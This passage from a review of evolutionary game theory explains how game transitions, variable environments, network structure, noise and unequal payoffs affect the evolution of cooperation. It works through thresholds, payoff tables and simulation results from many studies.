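In large populations where everyone has k neighbours, the threshold for favouring cooperation is the fixed-game threshold, k, minus a term for the transitions between games. Cooperation counts as favoured if a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a lone defector.

With four neighbours and benefits that differ by c, the threshold falls from 4 to 2.5. With 100 neighbours, it falls from 100 to 50.5. A richer game with a benefit of 51c and a poorer one with a benefit of 50c can therefore favour cooperation together, although each benefit is only about half of what cooperation would need in a fixed game. Su and colleagues mention a French high school where students had 36 contacts on average. If every student had exactly 36, the same difference in benefits would lower the threshold from 36 to 18.5.

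The long-run payoffs in the first table explain how such a small difference can have so large an effect. Only one player is replaced at a time, so almost every pair is playing the game that its current strategies lead to. Putting these payoffs into the σ rule for two-player games gives the formula above. Raising b₁ and b₂ together barely helps a cooperator on a highly connected network, because competitors receive almost as much of the extra benefit. Lowering b₂ alone reduces the payoff of every defector with a cooperative neighbour without reducing any cooperator's payoff.

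For k = 100 and benefits that differ by c, the thresholds under different rules are:

| Game after mutual cooperation | Game after a one-sided defection | b₁/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Richer | Poorer | 50.5 |
| Richer | Richer | 100 |
| Poorer | Poorer | 101 |
| Poorer | Richer | 150.5 |

On the network, the game that follows mutual defection has no effect, because two defectors earn nothing in either game. The game that follows one-sided defection matters, because cooperators keep cooperating with defectors. In Hilbe and colleagues' model, the game that follows mutual defection matters, because players who use win-stay, lose-shift start cooperating again after it.

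Pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in a fixed donation game, but when the game changes it does so if b₁ − b₂ > 2c, whatever the number of neighbours. The long-run payoffs then form a stag hunt in which cooperation is risk-dominant. The condition assumes that the population is large compared with the benefits. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* reports that with 100 players and a benefit of 100 in the poorer game, b₁ − b₂ must exceed about 4c.

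These results depend on each pair having its own game. On a common pasture, a defector lowers everyone's later payoffs equally and so keeps its advantage over cooperators. Hilbe and colleagues note that in one-shot models, environmental feedback cannot sustain cooperation if cooperators are at a disadvantage in every possible environment. In Su and colleagues' model, a defector worsens only the games it plays in, so two cooperators can keep playing the higher-paying game with each other.

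### Games of variable duration

If the seasons or a market cycle change the game, defecting has no effect on which game comes next. Pi and colleagues analysed this case for death-birth updating on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Each pair plays one game and then switches to another. The durations can follow any probability distribution, but only their averages affect the thresholds. If one game lasts 100 rounds on average and the other 50, the thresholds are the same as for a fixed game whose payoffs are two thirds of the first game's plus one third of the second's.

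With R = 1 and P = 0 in every game, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if the average of (T − R) + (P − S) is below 2/(k − 1), which is 2/3 for k = 4. In the first payoff table, this sum is 1 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0 for both the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. If pairs alternate between the prisoner's dilemma and either of the other games, selection with k = 4 favours cooperation as long as they play the prisoner's dilemma less than two thirds of the time.

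By Pi and colleagues' formula, a lone cooperator does better than pure chance only if the prisoner's dilemma takes up at most 54 per cent of the time when it alternates with the stag hunt, or at most 74 per cent when it alternates with the snowdrift game. The limits differ because a lone cooperator starts out surrounded by defectors, and cooperating with a defector is better than defecting in the snowdrift game but not in the stag hunt.

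Pi and colleagues confirmed their thresholds in simulations with uniformly and exponentially distributed durations. They report that variable games can promote cooperation, but this only means that averaging a harsher game with a milder one offsets some of its harshness. An average can meet the condition only if at least one of the games meets it alone. Transitions that depend on the players' actions do not have this limit, which is why Su and colleagues' two games could together favour cooperation even though each opposed it alone.

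### When transitions make cooperation harder

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* extends the calculation to networks of any shape and to other games. As before, mutual cooperation leads to the richer game and any other outcome leads to the poorer one. On a scale-free network, transitions between donation games whose benefits differ by c lowered the threshold for b₁/c from 9.92 to 6.84, but transitions raised the threshold in snowdrift games and two-player public goods games. On two large stars joined at their hubs, the threshold fell from 2.5 to 1.92 in the donation game but rose from 0.89 to 1.07 in the snowdrift game. Transitions also had opposite effects in these two games on real networks, including a karate club and a group of dolphins.

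The difference comes from the payoffs when only one player cooperates. In a donation game, a lone cooperator receives nothing from the partner, so moving to the poorer game hurts only the defector. In a snowdrift game, a driver who clears the road alone also benefits from the clear road, so moving to the poorer game lowers both players' payoffs by b₁ − b₂. A lone contributor to a public good also gets part of the benefit back, so the poorer game reduces the cooperator's payoff as well as the defector's.

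The higher thresholds also depend on the test used, which compares a lone cooperator's probability of taking over with the probability expected from pure chance. The transitions had no effect when the researchers instead compared a lone cooperator with a lone defector in the snowdrift game, on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

Another comparison is with a population that always plays the richer game. In a large well-mixed population, snowdrift games with transitions favour cooperation when b₁ + b₂ > 2.5c, while a fixed game does so when b > 1.25c. With c = 1, a fixed game with b = 1.35 favours cooperation, but adding a poorer game with b = 1.05 after every defection gives a sum of 2.4, which is too low. A fixed game with b = 1.05 doesn't favour cooperation either, but adding a richer game with b = 1.5 as a reward for mutual cooperation gives a sum of 2.55, which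 is enough. The same type of transition therefore harms cooperation when it adds a punishment to a good game and helps when it adds a reward to a poor one.

The thresholds for the joined stars exaggerate how much this matters for real snowdrift games. At the higher threshold, b₁ is 1.07c and b₂ is 0.07c. Nobody in the game with benefit b₂ would gain by clearing the road alone, so that game is no longer a snowdrift game.

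Hilbe and colleagues found that transitions also helped cooperation in public goods games, where a contributor shares in the benefit. Their players meet repeatedly and can withdraw cooperation after a defection, which fixed cooperators on a network cannot do. The two studies compare different strategies, and partly different games, so they disagree less about the effect of a changing environment than their conclusions suggest.

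### Transitions in groups

In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose public good can deteriorate. They used simulations because no formula exists for their model. Its 1,000 players belong to randomly formed groups of equal size, and each group plays either a richer or a poorer public goods game. A player compares itself with the highest earner in one of its groups. The larger the difference in payoff, the more likely it is to copy that player. Each of the player's groups then plays the richer game next with a probability equal to the group's share of cooperators raised to the power α.

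The exponent α measures how sensitive the environment is to defection. At α = 0, every group gets the richer game whatever its members do. When α is above 0, a single defector reduces the chance of the richer game less in a larger group. With one defector in a group of five, the chance is 80 per cent at α = 1 and 33 per cent at α = 5. With one defector in a pair, it is 50 per cent at α = 1 and 3 per cent at α = 5.

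In groups of three with r = 2.4 in the poorer game, greater sensitivity increased cooperation if r was 2.67 in the richer game, but made it collapse if r was only 2.58. All of these games are social dilemmas, since r is below the group size. Greater sensitivity reserves the richer game for groups with few defectors, which makes cooperation more profitable there. But it also sends mixed groups to the poorer game, where cooperation could not survive if that were the only game played. In the case where cooperation collapsed, about 91 per cent of the groups playing the richer game contained a defector, so greater sensitivity moved most of them to the poorer game.

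When the poorer game could sustain cooperation on its own, this risk disappeared. Greater sensitivity then either increased cooperation or left it roughly unchanged, depending on how much better the richer game was.

Wei and colleagues also varied the sensitivity separately for groups in the richer game and groups trying to return to it. Cooperation depended more on the sensitivity of the richer game, whether the overall effect was positive or negative. When every group in the poorer game returned automatically, most groups played the richer game, but many of them contained defectors.

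### A shared resource that changes gradually

In other models, the whole population depends on one resource, such as a fish stock, and the payoffs change continuously with its condition. In an influential 2016 version, Joshua Weitz and colleagues coupled the share of cooperators to the state of the environment and found that both could oscillate, according to *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026).

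A simple example shows why. Let n be the condition of the resource, from 0 when depleted to 1 when intact, and let x be the share of cooperators. In the intact environment, people play the donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, so cooperators earn 0.5 less than defectors. In the depleted environment the payoffs are reversed and cooperators earn 0.5 more. Between these extremes, their advantage is 0.5 − n. If cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors degrade it, the equations are

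dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.5 − n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1)

Cooperation spreads when the resource, n, is below one half, and the resource recovers when more than a third of the population cooperates. Suppose that 60 per cent cooperate and the resource is at one half. The resource improves, which makes defection profitable, and cooperators decline. Once they fall below a third, the resource shrinks until more than a third cooperate again. In this example, the share of cooperators cycles indefinitely between about 13 and 60 per cent, and the resource between about 12 and 88 per cent. Researchers call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

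With other payoffs, cycles near the balance point shrink if cooperating becomes less rewarding as more people cooperate at a given state of the resource, as in a snowdrift game. They grow if it becomes more rewarding, as in a stag hunt. The cycles also depend on the rule for imitation. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) replaces the replicator equation's linear response to payoff differences with a nonlinear one and finds limit cycles, which attract populations that start nearby. Andrew Tilman and colleagues extended the approach to resources that renew themselves, decay or have tipping points. Oscillations also appear in *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), where the condition of the resource differs from place to place.

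The cycles depend on the models' assumption that cooperating is more beneficial than defecting when the resource is depleted. This may not be true of many real resources. For example, when fish are scarce, a fisher may gain even more by taking the last of them.

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, removed the delay. In their model the current share of cooperators determines the environment immediately, so n equals x. The equation becomes

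dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)]

The square bracket is the cooperators' ordinary advantage. The factor 2x − 1 reverses it whenever fewer than half cooperate. A single equation of this kind cannot produce cycles, so the population always settles. For R = 3 and S = 1, it gives these results:

| Game in the intact environment | T, P | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 2 | Half cooperate |
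| Snowdrift | 3.5, 0 | Nobody cooperates, or two thirds do |
| Stag hunt | 2.5, 2 | Half cooperate, or everyone does |
| Harmony | 2, 0 | Nobody cooperates, or everyone does |

In the snowdrift and harmony games, the outcome depends on whether more than half the population cooperates at the start. Chen and colleagues state the same threshold for the stag hunt, but their equation gives two thirds. If 60 per cent of the population cooperated at the start, that share would therefore fall to one half.

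The feedback allows cooperation to survive in the prisoner's dilemma but can eliminate it in the harmony game. Both results follow from the assumption that degradation reverses all incentives, so a degraded environment rewards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and defection in the harmony game. Chen and colleagues made this assumption partly to avoid adding parameters. In their simulations on a square lattice, the outcome with no cooperation disappeared, and the share of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma settled at about 35 per cent.

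### Who controls the game and what players know

In most of these models, a fixed rule determines the next game from what players did or how much time has passed, and players do not choose it. Su and colleagues also considered transitions that affect only the players competing for an empty site, reasoning that these players have the strongest incentive to change their games. With four neighbours and benefits that differ by c, this raises the threshold from 2.5 to 2.74, still well below 4.

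Pi and colleagues asked which game an outside planner should impose to minimize the fitness difference between defectors and cooperators. The best choice may change as cooperation spreads. With the snowdrift game and the stag hunt from the first table of payoffs, the snowdrift game is better while fewer than half cooperate, and the stag hunt is better after that. The planner would therefore need to know the current share of cooperators.

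*Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition* (Yue, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models players whose reputations determine which game they play. Two players with above-average reputations play a high-value game, two without play a low-value game, and a mixed pair may play either. Cooperating raises a player's reputation, so defecting against one neighbour can worsen the player's games with all the others. In the simulations, reputation promoted cooperation. However, a good reputation also makes a player more likely to be copied regardless of payoffs, so the result does not isolate the effect of changing the game.

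Players with fixed strategies do not need to know which game they are in, but players who react to one another might use that information. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, compared populations with and without it, using the benefits of 1.8 and 1.3 from the start of this section. In one example, cooperation evolved when players knew which game they were in and mostly failed when they did not. Any defection in the richer game led to the poorer one, and the pair returned after one round whatever they did. Without information, win-stay, lose-shift players resume cooperation in the richer game, so a player who defects once earns 2.6 over three rounds, compared with 2.4 from continued cooperation. Informed players can wait and resume cooperation only in the poorer game, in which case the defector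 earns 2.1 over four rounds, compared with 3.2 from continued cooperation.

A small change to the rule reversed the effect of information. If the pair stays in the poorer game until at least one player cooperates, players who use win-stay, lose-shift must resume cooperation there, and defecting no longer benefits a player even when the two do not know which game they are in. Most players cooperated in both populations, but cooperation was more common without information. Informed players can choose from 256 simple strategies instead of 16, and some of these differ from win-stay, lose-shift only in situations that rarely arise. These variants can spread by chance and sometimes allow defectors to invade. However, information usually increased cooperation across the many transition rules that Kleshnina and colleagues examined.

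## Simulations of one game at a time

Most of the formulas for networks assume weak selection. When payoffs matter more, exact solutions are feasible only on special structures such as stars, according to Wang and colleagues. Researchers therefore simulate the population on a computer. Simulations can also handle larger populations. A laptop can easily simulate 160,000 players, while the largest population in an exact weak-selection calculation has about 5,000.

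### How a simulation runs

Perc and colleagues describe the standard simulation of a public goods game on a square lattice. Each player starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. The computer then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a player at random, and then one of that player's neighbours.
2. It adds up what each of the two earns in the five groups of five to which they belong.
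3. The neighbour adopts the first player's strategy with the probability given by the Fermi function.

Suppose that r = 4 and a straight border separates cooperators from defectors. A cooperator on the border shares in 18 contributions across its five groups. Each is worth 0.8 to it, and it contributes 5 in total, so it earns 9.4. The defector opposite shares in 7 contributions and earns 5.6. With K = 0.5, if the computer picks the cooperator first, the defector adopts the cooperator's strategy with probability 0.9995. If it picks the defector first, the cooperator switches to defection with probability 0.0005.

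One round consists of as many repetitions as there are players, so a round on a 400 by 400 lattice takes 160,000 repetitions. Researchers typically run 10,000 to a million rounds before measuring the average share of cooperators. They also need large lattices, with sides of 200 to 1,600 players, because on a small lattice the last cooperators can disappear by accident, and copying cannot bring them back. These demands are greatest where cooperators are close to extinction, because the population then changes very slowly. Szabó and Fáth mention runs of several weeks on a personal computer to measure a share of about 1 per cent accurately.

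### The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game

Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators and defectors coexist in the weak prisoner's dilemma (reward R = 1, S = P = 0) on a square lattice with K = 0.4 when the temptation T is between 0.952 and 1.073. The game is a dilemma only when T is above 1, so cooperators survive in the dilemma only if the temptation exceeds the reward by less than about 7 per cent.

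Even this narrow range depends on the noise level, K. At T = 1.03, cooperators survive only if K is between about 0.08 and 1.15. If noise is almost absent or extremely high, they cannot survive at any T above 1.

Cooperation does not depend on this intermediate level of noise in networks with many connected triangles. Suppose each player belongs to two triangles, and three cooperators fill one triangle among defectors. Each cooperator earns 2, and the defectors next to them earn T. If one of these defectors switches to cooperating, the other defector in its triangle has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, while the cooperator that belongs to both triangles earns 3. As long as T is below 1.5, the remaining defector is likely to switch too, which completes a second triangle of cooperators. The square lattice has no triangles, so cooperators cannot spread this way there.

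The timing of updates also matters. If players have eight neighbours and all copy their most successful neighbour at once, a straight front of cooperators advances whenever T is below 5/3. When players update one at a time and sometimes err, the fronts become irregular, which favours defectors, and cooperation fails at a lower T.

*Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) uses a single model to compare different games under similar conditions. Players on a lattice have eight neighbours and play in groups of five. Each further contribution in a group is worth a fixed fraction of the previous one, and this fraction and the cost of contributing determine which game the group plays. For the results in the table, players copy a random neighbour only if that neighbour earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

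| Game | Value of each further contribution | Cooperators in a well-mixed population | Cooperators on the lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | Nothing | 50% | About a third |
| Snowdrift | 50% of the previous one | 50% | About 50% |
| Snowdrift | 80% of the previous one | 50% | Nearly everyone, except in patches |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 90% of the previous one | None | About a third |

The lattice helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but can help or harm them in the snowdrift game. Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the two-player snowdrift game.

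The payoffs from the first table of games explain the difference. In the snowdrift game, a lone cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns 2 and each neighbour earns 1.5, so cooperation spreads outwards. A cooperator at the tip of a branch earns 2.5, but a defector in a gap between branches, with two cooperating neighbours, earns 3, so the gaps do not fill. The cooperators end up in thin branches, which Science News' *Generous Players* calls "tendrils", and are exposed to defectors there. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator at the tip of a branch earns −0.5, less than any defector. Branches therefore disappear, and the remaining cooperators form the compact clusters shown in EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial.

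These results depend on the updating rule. In the prisoner's dilemma from the table, about 18 per cent of players cooperated under birth-death updating and about 90 per cent under death-birth updating. Under both rules, the lattice also increased cooperation in all three snowdrift games, including the one where it had reduced cooperation before.

The lattice gives cooperators only limited help in the prisoner's dilemma under every rule. Hauert estimates that cooperators in groups of five survive only if the net benefit of mutual cooperation is more than three times the net cost of cooperating alone. For pairs, this ratio has to be about ten, which corresponds to a b/c of about 11 in the donation game.

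### Stag hunts on different networks

Hauert found that the lattice clearly favours cooperators in games with two stable outcomes. Under all three updating rules, cooperation could take over from a much smaller starting share of cooperators than in a well-mixed population.

His players imitate their neighbours. The network makes less difference when players instead choose the best response to their neighbours' current actions. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, simulated such players on networks of about 1,000 people with six neighbours on average. They compared random networks, scale-free networks, a network of scientific co-authors, and artificial networks with a similar community structure. Two stag hunters earned 1 each, two hare hunters earned 0, and they varied T and S.

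When half of the players on a scale-free or random network hunted stag at the start, almost every run ended with everyone hunting the same animal. They hunted stag where that was risk-dominant and hare elsewhere. One would expect this from best response, since players initially face about as many stag hunters as hare hunters.

When only 5 per cent of players hunted stag at the start, stag hunting won only if T was low and S was close to zero. At that share, most neighbours of a stag hunter have just one stag hunter among their own neighbours. A player with six neighbours, one of them a stag hunter, gets a higher payoff from hunting stag than from hunting hare only if 1 + 5S is greater than T. At T = 0.2, S must therefore be above −0.16, whereas stag hunting is risk-dominant for any S above −0.8. Stag hunting won over a wider range of T and S when players chose at random in 2 per cent of updates.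 The results were the mirror image when only 5 per cent hunted hare at the start.

On the social networks, both behaviours often survived if players made no errors. As Morris's work on cohesive groups predicts, a behaviour that gains a majority in a community is hard to displace from outside. The same happened in a simpler game in which players only had to match each other's convention. Matching on the better convention gave a payoff of 0.55 and matching on the other gave 0.45, yet about 16 per cent of the scientists used the worse one at the end. With random errors, such communities usually switched, because the other behaviour could arise inside them and spread.

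Tomassini and Pestelacci point out that risk dominance did not always decide the outcome, contrary to the long-run theory. But each run lasted about 5,500 updates per player, far shorter than the period that theory describes.

### Public goods on a lattice

In the linear public goods game on a square lattice with groups of five, cooperators survive if r is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors if r is above 5.49. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives these values for an intermediate level of noise and reports that the share of cooperators changes gradually at both thresholds. The lattice has a smaller effect on the pairwise game. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (2021) reports the same threshold of 3.74 for the public goods game and a threshold of T = 1.0655 for the prisoner's dilemma, while the limits in a well-mixed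 population would be r = 5 and T = 1. The lattice helps cooperators because it keeps neighbourhoods stable. In *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022), cooperation again required r to exceed the group size when the players' partners were constantly reshuffled.

Defectors can survive when r is between 5 and 5.49, even though a player who contributes then gets back more than it puts in. When r = 5.2, a single defector among cooperators earns 20.8 and each of its neighbours earns 18.9, so the neighbours tend to copy it. The defector would earn 21 if it contributed, but players who imitate others don't consider what they would earn by switching.

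The effect of noise depends on group size. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, compared groups of two and five on the square lattice. With groups of two, cooperators survived at the lowest r when noise was intermediate, and the lattice gave no advantage if noise was very low or very high. With groups of five, less noise always helped cooperators survive.

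Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this to shared groups. Diagonal neighbours on a square lattice share two groups of five, which connects them much as a link would and so forms triangles. On a triangular lattice, which already has triangles, low noise was best both for groups of two and for groups of seven.

Perc and colleagues conclude that group interactions make the differences between lattices irrelevant. This holds for the general effect of noise on cooperators' survival, but the threshold for r still differs between lattices. Noise can also have a different effect on the number of cooperators than on their chance of surviving. *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation* (Guan, Wu and Wang, 2007) found that more noise could raise the share of cooperators, lower it, or do first one and then the other, depending on r and on whether players updated simultaneously.

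In the lattice simulations that Perc and colleagues review, clusters of cooperators in groups of 301 could expand even when r was very low relative to group size. But as defectors became rare, each had more cooperators to exploit, and defectors invaded the clusters again. Larger groups therefore do not simply make the lattice behave like a well-mixed population.

Requiring a minimum number of contributors can also help cooperators on a lattice. In groups of 25 with r = 15, only a moderate share of players cooperated when the group needed two contributors, but nearly all did when it needed 17. A high minimum makes contributions worthless where cooperators are scattered, but where enough of them happen to be close together, they do well and spread.

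### Unequal numbers of neighbours

Cooperators can do much better on scale-free networks than on lattices. Szabó and Fáth explain this with an example of two linked hubs, one a cooperator and the other a defector, each with 49 further neighbours. If they play the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and half of the neighbours cooperate at first, the defecting hub earns about 38 and the cooperating hub about 25. Both earn far more than their neighbours, who therefore tend to copy them. The defecting hub then loses the cooperators it was exploiting, while the cooperating hub gains partners. If all the neighbours copied their own hub, the cooperating hub would earn 49 and the defecting hub only 1.5, so the defecting hub would be likely to switch to cooperation.

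The increase in cooperation depends on hubs earning more because they play more games. In other simulations that Szabó and Fáth review, dividing each player's payoff by its number of neighbours removed most of the increase.

Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco extended this work to public goods games in 2008. As in the calculations, each player and its neighbours form a group, so a player with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups. A cooperator can either contribute a fixed amount to each group or divide a fixed total among them. The choice only changes the scale of the payoffs on a lattice, where everyone belongs to the same number of groups, but on a scale-free network it determines whether cooperating hubs do well.

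Consider a hub with 49 neighbours, each of whom has four neighbours, and let r = 1.5. If half of the other players cooperate, the average payoffs are:

| | Each cooperator pays 1 per group | Each cooperator pays 1 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub | −5.1 | 5.3 |
| Defecting hub | 30.1 | 6.0 |
| Defecting neighbour of a cooperating hub | 3.3 | 0.6 |

With a fixed sum per group, the cooperating hub contributes 50 in total and earns less than its defecting neighbours, so they have no reason to copy it. With a fixed total, it contributes 0.02 to each group and earns almost as much as a defecting hub. Its neighbours then copy it, as in the two-player game.

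In the simulations of Santos and colleagues, unequal networks promoted cooperation mainly when cooperators contributed a fixed total, split among their games. According to Perc and colleagues, cooperators could then survive when r was only 0.3 times the average group size, less than half the value needed on lattices. Everyone cooperated at values of r too low for any cooperation on regular networks. This is strong evidence that diversity can help, but only if people with many commitments contribute little to each. A person who gives the same amount of time to every club they join is closer to the other version of the model, in which cooperators contribute a fixed amount to each game.

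In later simulations described in the same review, cooperation was harder to establish when players with similar numbers of neighbours tended to be linked to each other, and easier when hubs were linked to players with few neighbours. Cooperation also increased when poorly connected players contributed more than hubs, or when hubs received a larger share of the returns.

### Abrupt transitions in groups of three

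The share of cooperators changes gradually at the thresholds on the square lattice. In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) found that the share changes abruptly in populations that play both two-player and three-player games on a random hypergraph. The two-player game is the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The three-player game has the same payoffs when a player's two partners both cooperate or both defect. But in the main example, if one partner cooperates and the other defects, the player gets 2.5 more by cooperating than by defecting.

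Let δ be the fraction of games with three players and x the share of cooperators. In a well-mixed population, the average advantage of cooperating is

f − g = 6δx(1 − x) − 0.5

If δ is below one third, this is negative for every x and cooperation dies out. When δ is just above one third, there is a stable state in which about half the population cooperates. When half of the games have three players, the population settles at 79 per cent cooperators if it starts with more than 21 per cent, and cooperation dies out if it starts with fewer. Simulations of 1,000 players, each taking part in an average of 20 games, agreed closely with these predictions.

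Civilini and colleagues present group interactions as a new explanation for why cooperation survives. But the well-mixed calculation gives the same jump, so the payoffs must cause it rather than the structure of the hypergraph. The three-player game rewards a player for being the second cooperator, much like a public good that needs two contributors. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) found that when all groups have the same size, the shape of the returns determines whether the change is gradual or abrupt. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) reports that simulations with groups and with pairs show the same critical behaviour, so groups do not create a new kind of transition.

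The placement of the groups can still change what happens at an abrupt transition. Rao and Huang (2026), in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games*, built a network of pairwise links with many triangles. In one version, every triangle was also a group of three, so every pair of players in a group was linked, a structure called a simplicial complex. The other version kept the same pairwise links but grouped players at random.

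When each further contribution added more than the one before, runs on the random version near the transition mostly ended with almost everyone cooperating or almost everyone defecting. On the simplicial complex, the final share of cooperators could be almost anything in between, and different players ended up cooperating in different runs. When each further contribution added less than the one before, the transition was gradual in both versions, and linking all the group members only made the results more variable.

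Rao and Huang tested the cause by placing small numbers of cooperators on the network. On the simplicial complex, cooperators in areas with many triangles often survived because the groups that supported them overlapped. That overlap also kept cooperation from spreading further. In the random version, small clusters usually died out, but a large enough cluster could spread through groups that reached across the whole network. Moving only 20 per cent of the groups to random places brought back much of the division into two outcomes.

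The intermediate states are less certain to last. The main runs had 150,000 individual updates, or 300 per player in a population of 500, far fewer than in the usual lattice simulations. The game is also not always a dilemma. At the transition in the random version, r was 2.75, so contributing 1 in a pair returned 1.375 to the contributor. Contributing was a net loss only in groups of three.

### Strong and weak selection compared

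Under pairwise comparison, the weak-selection calculations found that a lattice gives cooperators no help. In the simulations, cooperators on lattices survive under the same rule. The values for the square lattice show how the two results fit together:

| Game | Weak selection favours cooperation if | Both strategies survive in simulations if |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | T is below 1 | T is between 0.952 and 1.073 |
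| Public goods game, groups of five | r is above 5 | r is between 3.74 and 5.49 |

The range of coexistence includes the weak-selection threshold in both games. Stronger selection therefore lets cooperators survive where weak selection would favour defectors, but also lets defectors survive where weak selection would favour cooperators. In Szabó and Fáth's results for the prisoner's dilemma, both ends of the range approach T = 1 as noise becomes very large, so the simulations agree with the weak-selection calculation where its assumption holds.

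Part of the explanation is how clusters form. Under weak selection, the pattern on the lattice comes almost entirely from random copying, so cooperators and the neighbours they compete with have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average. Under strong selection, isolated cooperators soon disappear, and most of those that remain are in clusters where they support one another.

In the Fermi function, K also determines how much the size of a payoff difference matters. If a cooperator earns Δ more than a neighbouring defector, the probability that the cooperator's strategy replaces the defector's, minus the probability of the reverse, is tanh(Δ/2K). With K = 100, this is 0.01 for a lead of 2 and 0.04 for a lead of 8, so a few defectors with very high payoffs can outweigh many cooperators with small leads. With K = 0.5, the values are 0.96 and almost 1, so how often cooperators are ahead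 matters much more than how far ahead they are.

In the calculations, a strategy succeeds if it is more likely to take over than it would be by chance, whereas in the simulations it usually succeeds if it is still present after a long run. In a finite population without random errors, one of the strategies must eventually disappear, but on a large lattice this can take far longer than any simulation, so a run in which cooperators last for a million rounds does not prove that they would last indefinitely.

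Simulations are also less reliable when there are more than two strategies. Perc and colleagues warn that the most stable combination of strategies may form too slowly to appear on a small lattice, so the simulation settles on a different one. Larger lattices and carefully chosen starting patterns can correct this error. But more runs cannot establish which updating rule and level of noise describe real people, and a threshold such as r = 3.74 holds only for the rule and noise used in the simulation.

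## Simulations of different games in one population

In the simulations described so far, all players faced the same payoffs. When payoffs differ between players, or when each player plays two different games, cooperation often survives where it would die out in a single game. The cause is hard to identify because different games also make earnings more unequal. Unequal earnings can promote cooperation even when everyone plays the same game, as happens with the hubs of scale-free networks.

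### Players with different payoff matrices

Wang and colleagues' model, which they illustrated with two drivers in a narrow street, starts from the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which S = 0. A randomly chosen share ρ of the players have a different S. Half of them have S = +Δ, which makes their game a snowdrift game, and the other half have S = −Δ, which makes it an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. These changes cancel out, so the average matrix is still the weak prisoner's dilemma. Each player calculates payoffs with their own matrix and keeps it throughout, even when they copy a neighbour's strategy.

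Wang and colleagues report that cooperation dies out in a well-mixed population at any T above 1, as it would if everyone played the game with the average payoff matrix. Cooperators with a negative S disappear first and those with a positive S last.

However, this does not follow from their copying rule when selection is strong. When cooperators are rare, one with S = 0.2 earns about 0.2 per game from the defectors it meets, while defectors earn almost nothing from one another, so other players tend to copy the cooperator. For T = 1.1, Δ = 0.2 and K = 0.1, with half the players in each group and payoffs averaged over all opponents, gains and losses balance when about 41 per cent of the population cooperates. At that point, 52 per cent of the players with a positive S and 29 per cent of those with a negative S cooperate. The share of cooperators approaches zero only as selection becomes weak.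 By this calculation, the mechanism can also work without a network, although Wang and colleagues call it unique to structured populations.

The main simulations used a square lattice with 10,000 players, K = 0.1 and up to 200,000 rounds. With a larger Δ, cooperators survived at higher values of T, and the population's average payoff rose. At T = 1.1, cooperation increased both with Δ and with the share of players whose matrix differed from the average one. Players with a positive S cooperated most. Those with a negative S also cooperated more than players in a population where everyone had S = 0, even though they faced a stricter dilemma.

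Wang and colleagues attribute this to who copies whom. Players with a positive S often become successful cooperators, and their neighbours copy them. In runs with Δ = 0.2, players with a negative S copied those with a positive S more often than the reverse, and cooperation rose above its level in the single game only where this imbalance was large. Being copied helps cooperators but harms defectors, as it does for hubs on a scale-free network.

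The shape of the Fermi function matters too. On a ragged border at T = 1.1, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector may each have two cooperating neighbours. The defector then earns 2.2, while the cooperator earns 2 if S = 0, 2.4 if S = 0.2 and 1.6 if S = −0.2. With K = 0.1, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.12, 0.88 or 0.002 respectively. If cooperators with S = 0.2 and S = −0.2 are equally common, the average probability is 0.44, almost four times that in the single game, although the cooperators' average payoff is still 2.

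### Different games or unequal payoffs

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the inequality in payoffs rather than to playing different games in itself, and two of their further tests support this.

In the first test, S was +Δ or −Δ with equal probability each time a game was played, so no player had a lasting advantage and everyone played both games equally often. Cooperation still rose above its level in the single game, but by less than with fixed matrices, so lasting differences between players are helpful but not necessary. One would expect this smaller rise from the ragged border, where the cooperator meets two defectors and, half of the time, a gain from one cancels a loss to the other. Its average chance of being copied is 0.28, between the 0.12 of the single game and the 0.44 with fixed matrices.

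In the second test, Wang and colleagues used a scale-free network and divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours to remove the usual advantage of hubs. Only the best-connected 2 per cent of players had S = +Δ. Everyone else had a slightly negative S that kept the average at zero. With Δ = 0.8, for example, their S was about −0.016, which made their game almost the same as the weak prisoner's dilemma. Yet cooperators survived over nearly the whole range of T that the researchers examined. A few players with better payoffs can evidently have a large effect if many others can copy them.

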